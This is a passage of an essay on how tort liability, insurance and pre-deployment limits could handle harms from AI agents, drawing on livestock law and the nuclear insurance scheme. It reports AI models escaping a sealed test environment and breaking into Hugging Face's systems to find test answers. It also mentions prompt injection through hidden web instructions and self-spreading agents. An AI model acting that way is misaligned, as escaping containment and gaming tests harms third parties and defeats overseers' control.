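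American law is another obstacle. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the U.S. Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If one of the ten accidents cost its victims $1 million, the award above would be a hundred times the compensation. Missouri's railway law, which the Court upheld, only doubled the damages.

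Developers might also learn to prevent small, embarrassing accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil accepts this in a reply to a reader of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and would therefore make the damages award depend heavily on whether preventing the small harm also makes the large one less likely. The award would then be much larger for an AI agent that deceived patients than for one that misread a price feed. Weil also concedes, in a post for LawAI, that liability works poorly for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to give any warning.

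A near miss occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing models' hacking ability in a sealed environment with the models' safeguards switched off. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software containing them, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, where they expected to find the test's answers. CSIS reports that Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI, so it was a third party. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full log of what the agents did and for $100 million worth of computing for community defences, but OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS wrote. Because the break-in caused no reported damage, an award based on the victim's loss would be tiny, even though the incident was alarming.

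A deeper objection, from *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), is that rules designed to hold humans accountable will fail once AIs can operate without human oversight. The damages Weil proposes could still influence the earlier human decision to build or release such a system, but they can do little after that, especially if a catastrophe has destroyed the company or the courts.

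### What insurers will cover

Compulsory insurance works only if insurers are willing to sell it. In January 2026, three standard exclusions for generative AI became available to American insurers. The broadest, according to Insurance Journal (2026), removes cover from a general business policy for bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation, whenever generative AI is involved. For other kinds of policy, the insurer W.R. Berkley wrote a broader exclusion that applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS points out that a company could lose its cover just because a plaintiff mentions AI in the complaint.

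More than 60 insurance groups have asked state regulators for permission to use AI exclusions, and CSIS cites a report that regulators approved over 80% of requests. Approval doesn't show that insurers are using the exclusions. AIG received permission but said it had no current plans to use its exclusion, and in July 2026 someone who helped write the standard exclusions told Insurance Journal he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. The "retreat" in the title of the CSIS report is therefore partly a forecast. Fathom, which sponsored the CSIS report, also promotes the independent checks on AI that the report recommends.

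Cyber insurers have mostly been clarifying how their policies apply to AI instead of excluding it, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). These policies usually require a security event such as a break-in. A loss that an agent causes while using access its owner gave it may not count as one, and some insurers may decide that cyber insurance doesn't cover a costly decision by an agent working as designed.

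A few specialist firms sell AI insurance. Armilla AI (2026) covers businesses that use AI, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) requires customers to pass a safety certification with outside tests every quarter. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC's prices would reflect how safe the agent is. Testudo raised its coverage limit with backing from the underwriter Atrium.

| Cover | Maximum per customer | Main terms |
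|---|---|---|
| Testudo | $9.25 million | Claims against businesses that deploy generative AI |
| Armilla | $25 million | Includes agents' wrong decisions, others' financial losses, defamation and property damage |
| AIUC | $50 million | Customer must pass and keep certification |
| OpenAI's own cover, as reported in 2025 | $300 million | Emerging AI risks |

Armilla's announcement doesn't include a price. The closest figure to a published price comes from a survey that CSIS cites, in which more than two-thirds of corporate insurance buyers said they would pay at least 10% more for generative AI cover.

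Armilla's terms seem to fit the case of the shop with the 400 cancelled orders, but liability insurance pays only what the deployer legally owes. If a court refuses to compensate purely financial loss, the shop gets nothing, even if the deployer has $25 million of cover.

Insurers worry most about many agents failing together. Suppose one insurer covers 10,000 deployers, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in a year. If their accidents are unrelated, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, and almost always between 70 and 130. If they all run the same model and one flaw would affect every copy, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The average is $100 million a year in both cases, but in the second the insurer needs a far larger reserve to avoid becoming judgment-proof itself.

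The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect a dedicated insurance market for AI to develop, as one did for cyber risks. The cyber market took about twenty years to develop, and Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that its insurers competed more on price and breadth of cover than on making customers secure. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) adds that policyholders' lawyers sometimes hide findings about what went wrong, because those findings could prove negligence. Strict liability might reduce the incentive to hide them, since victims wouldn't need to prove carelessness, but a company facing punitive damages would still have strong reason to do so.

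### The nuclear precedent

Congress faced a similar shortage of insurance for nuclear power and passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. The Act now requires the operator of a large reactor to buy as much private insurance as is available, which was $500 million as of 2024. If an accident costs more, every reactor owner in the country contributes up to about $158 million per reactor. If losses exceed both layers, Congress has promised to consider further compensation.

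The second layer gives each operator a reason to care about its competitors' safety. A fence-in rule doesn't, since a rancher pays nothing when his neighbour's cows escape. A shared fund could have the same effect as the second layer on the few companies that build the most capable models. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests a mutual insurer owned by those companies as one option. CSIS describes an industry proposal for an AI version of the layered scheme, with about $500 million of private cover and a pool in the low tens of billions.

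The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called for compulsory AI insurance modeled on the nuclear industry's, but CSIS thinks the comparison has limits. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors, all in known places under one regulator, and an accident at one is a single event. A flaw in an AI model could cause losses at thousands of unrelated businesses. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) also predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". Such disputes can be slow and expensive. The drug company Merck and its insurers fought over whether a 2017 cyberattack was an act of war, with about $1.4 billion at stake, and settled only in January 2024.

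Price-Anderson also caps what operators owe, so it recreates the judgment-proof problem for the worst accidents. The United States relies on regulation rather than liability to prevent those accidents. An operator needs a licence before it can run a reactor, and federal inspectors can shut the reactor down.

### Harms with no boundary to fence

A fence-out rule would make no sense for defamation by an AI agent, because the false statement appears on someone else's page, where the victim has no way to block it. Compensation can work reasonably well, since there is one victim who knows what was said, though the sums in dispute vary enormously. CSIS mentions a $110 million defamation claim against Google over its AI-written search summaries.

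Bodily injury is similar, except that money can't restore a life. The old cattle rule is little help because it rarely imposed strict liability for injuries to people, so ordinary injury law is a better starting point. However, the standard AI exclusions in insurance policies threaten to remove the coverage that would pay such claims.

Victims of fraud can sometimes protect themselves with little effort. The engineering firm Arup lost $25 million to criminals who used AI to imitate its executives. A company can guard against this by requiring a second employee to confirm large transfers through a known phone number, which is about as close to a lawful fence as this kind of harm allows. A pensioner who hears what seems to be a grandchild's voice asking for money has no colleague to make that check, so a rule that worked for Arup would be cruel to the pensioner.

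Harm spread thinly over many people is the hardest of these to compensate. If an agent overcharges two million people by $3 each, the total is $6 million, but nobody will spend $200 to recover $3. People in Shasta County could ignore small losses because their own animals would stray sooner or later, but the overcharged people can't expect their losses to balance out in this way. A class action can combine their claims unless they have signed contracts that forbid it. A regulator can also impose a fine, which wouldn't repay anyone but would make overcharging unprofitable.

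### Texas cattle fever

Cattle could also do harm that neither a fence nor a damages award could properly deal with. Texas cattle carried ticks that spread a disease now called Texas cattle fever. The Texas cattle were largely immune, but when they went north, local cattle caught the disease and often died.

A northern farmer had great difficulty proving who was responsible for infecting his cattle. The Texas animals looked healthy. Their ticks dropped off and laid eggs, and the farmer's cattle fell ill weeks after the herd had gone, perhaps after several other herds had passed too. Nobody proved that ticks carried the disease until Theobald Smith and Frederick Kilborne published their experiments in 1893.

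States responded mainly with quarantines, starting in the 1850s. Kansas repeatedly moved its quarantine line west as settlers arrived, and in 1885 it closed the whole state to Texas cattle for most of the year. The federal government later drew its own line, and in 1906 it began eradicating the ticks, largely by having ranchers dip their cattle in chemicals. By 1943 it had cleared the ticks from the whole country except a strip along the Mexican border.

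States still used damages. Iowa made people liable if they let Texas cattle roam and spread Texas fever, unless the animals had first spent a winter further north. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld that law in *Kimmish v. Ball* (1889). In *Railroad Company v. Husen* (1878), it had earlier struck down a Missouri law that kept out all Texas cattle, sick or healthy, for eight months of the year, because the law went further than the danger required.

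The closest AI equivalent would be an agent that spreads copies of itself or passes malicious instructions to other agents. By the time anyone noticed, the damage might be widespread and its source impossible to prove. Limits before deployment make more sense for this risk than compensation afterwards. They could include tests, restrictions on internet access or a release to only a few users. Anthropic has voluntarily done something similar by restricting its Mythos models, which are exceptionally good at finding software flaws, to organisations it has vetted.

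Such limits also burden harmless agents, as Missouri's law burdened ranchers with healthy cattle. Requiring dipping was better in this respect, because ranchers could move cattle they had treated. A licence that developers earn by passing tests would work the same way, if the tests were good enough. Tight restrictions on access also make models harder to insure, because insurers can't examine a model they aren't allowed to use. Quarantines can also fail, as the escape into Hugging Face's systems during a test in a sealed environment showed. A developer whose quarantine fails should still have to pay for the damage.

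### When someone else opens the gate

A rancher usually isn't strictly liable when a stranger opens the gate and lets the livestock out. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the livestock rule doesn't cover harm caused by another person's misconduct if nobody could have expected that misconduct. The rule for wild animals is stricter. A tiger's keeper stays liable even if a stranger was unexpectedly careless with the cage.

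Someone who hides instructions in a web page that a shopping agent then obeys is like a stranger who opens a gate and lets livestock out. But deployers know that attackers do this, so the livestock exception shouldn't protect the deployer, even if agents aren't held to the stricter rule for wild animals. The attacker should pay too, but victims will seldom find him, and he may be unable to pay a judgment.

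The case is different when a customer uses an agent to commit a crime. In July 2026, the security firm Sysdig described a ransomware attack in which a person chose the target and an AI agent did everything else. The customer is plainly responsible. Making the deployer strictly liable as well would be like making a hardware shop pay for every burglary committed with its crowbars. But a deployer, unlike the shop, can often see what its agent is doing and stop it. A negligence rule seems a fair compromise. The deployer would pay if it ignored signs of crime that a careful company would have caught.

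Once a developer has published an open-weight model, it can't control the downloaded copies. So if the model is capable of very serious harm, the decision to publish is the last point at which the law can do much good.

### Liability or limits before deployment

Liability is a suitable remedy for a harm if victims can show who caused it and someone can pay compensation. If either is seriously in doubt, legal requirements need to apply before the agent starts running.

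| Harm | Main remedy | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A shop's lost orders or deleted files | Liability | Courts willing to compensate financial loss |
| Defamation or injury to a few people | Liability | Insurance without broad AI exclusions |
| Small losses to very many people | Class actions and fines | A regulator or lawyer able to detect the pattern |
| One loss beyond the deployer's means | Liability with compulsory insurance | Insurers able to check precautions |
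| The same flaw in thousands of agents | A shared industry fund and gradual release | A clear definition of the event |
| Self-spreading agents or a catastrophe | Limits before deployment | Tests that predict real behaviour |
| Crimes using a published model | Limits before publication, if the model is very dangerous | Evidence of what the model can do |

A legislature could also combine the two approaches by letting a deployer expand only as far as its insurance allows. Suppose each customer's agent can spend at most $1,000 and the deployer has $25 million of cover. If the cover had to pay for every agent losing the full amount at once, the deployer could serve at most 25,000 customers. A deployer with 5 million customers would need $5 billion of cover, which no AI insurer sells. That requirement is too strict for ordinary shopping agents, which are very unlikely to all lose the full $1,000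 on the same day, so a regulator could require cover for a less extreme failure. The regulator would still have to estimate how many agents might fail together, with almost no accident data.
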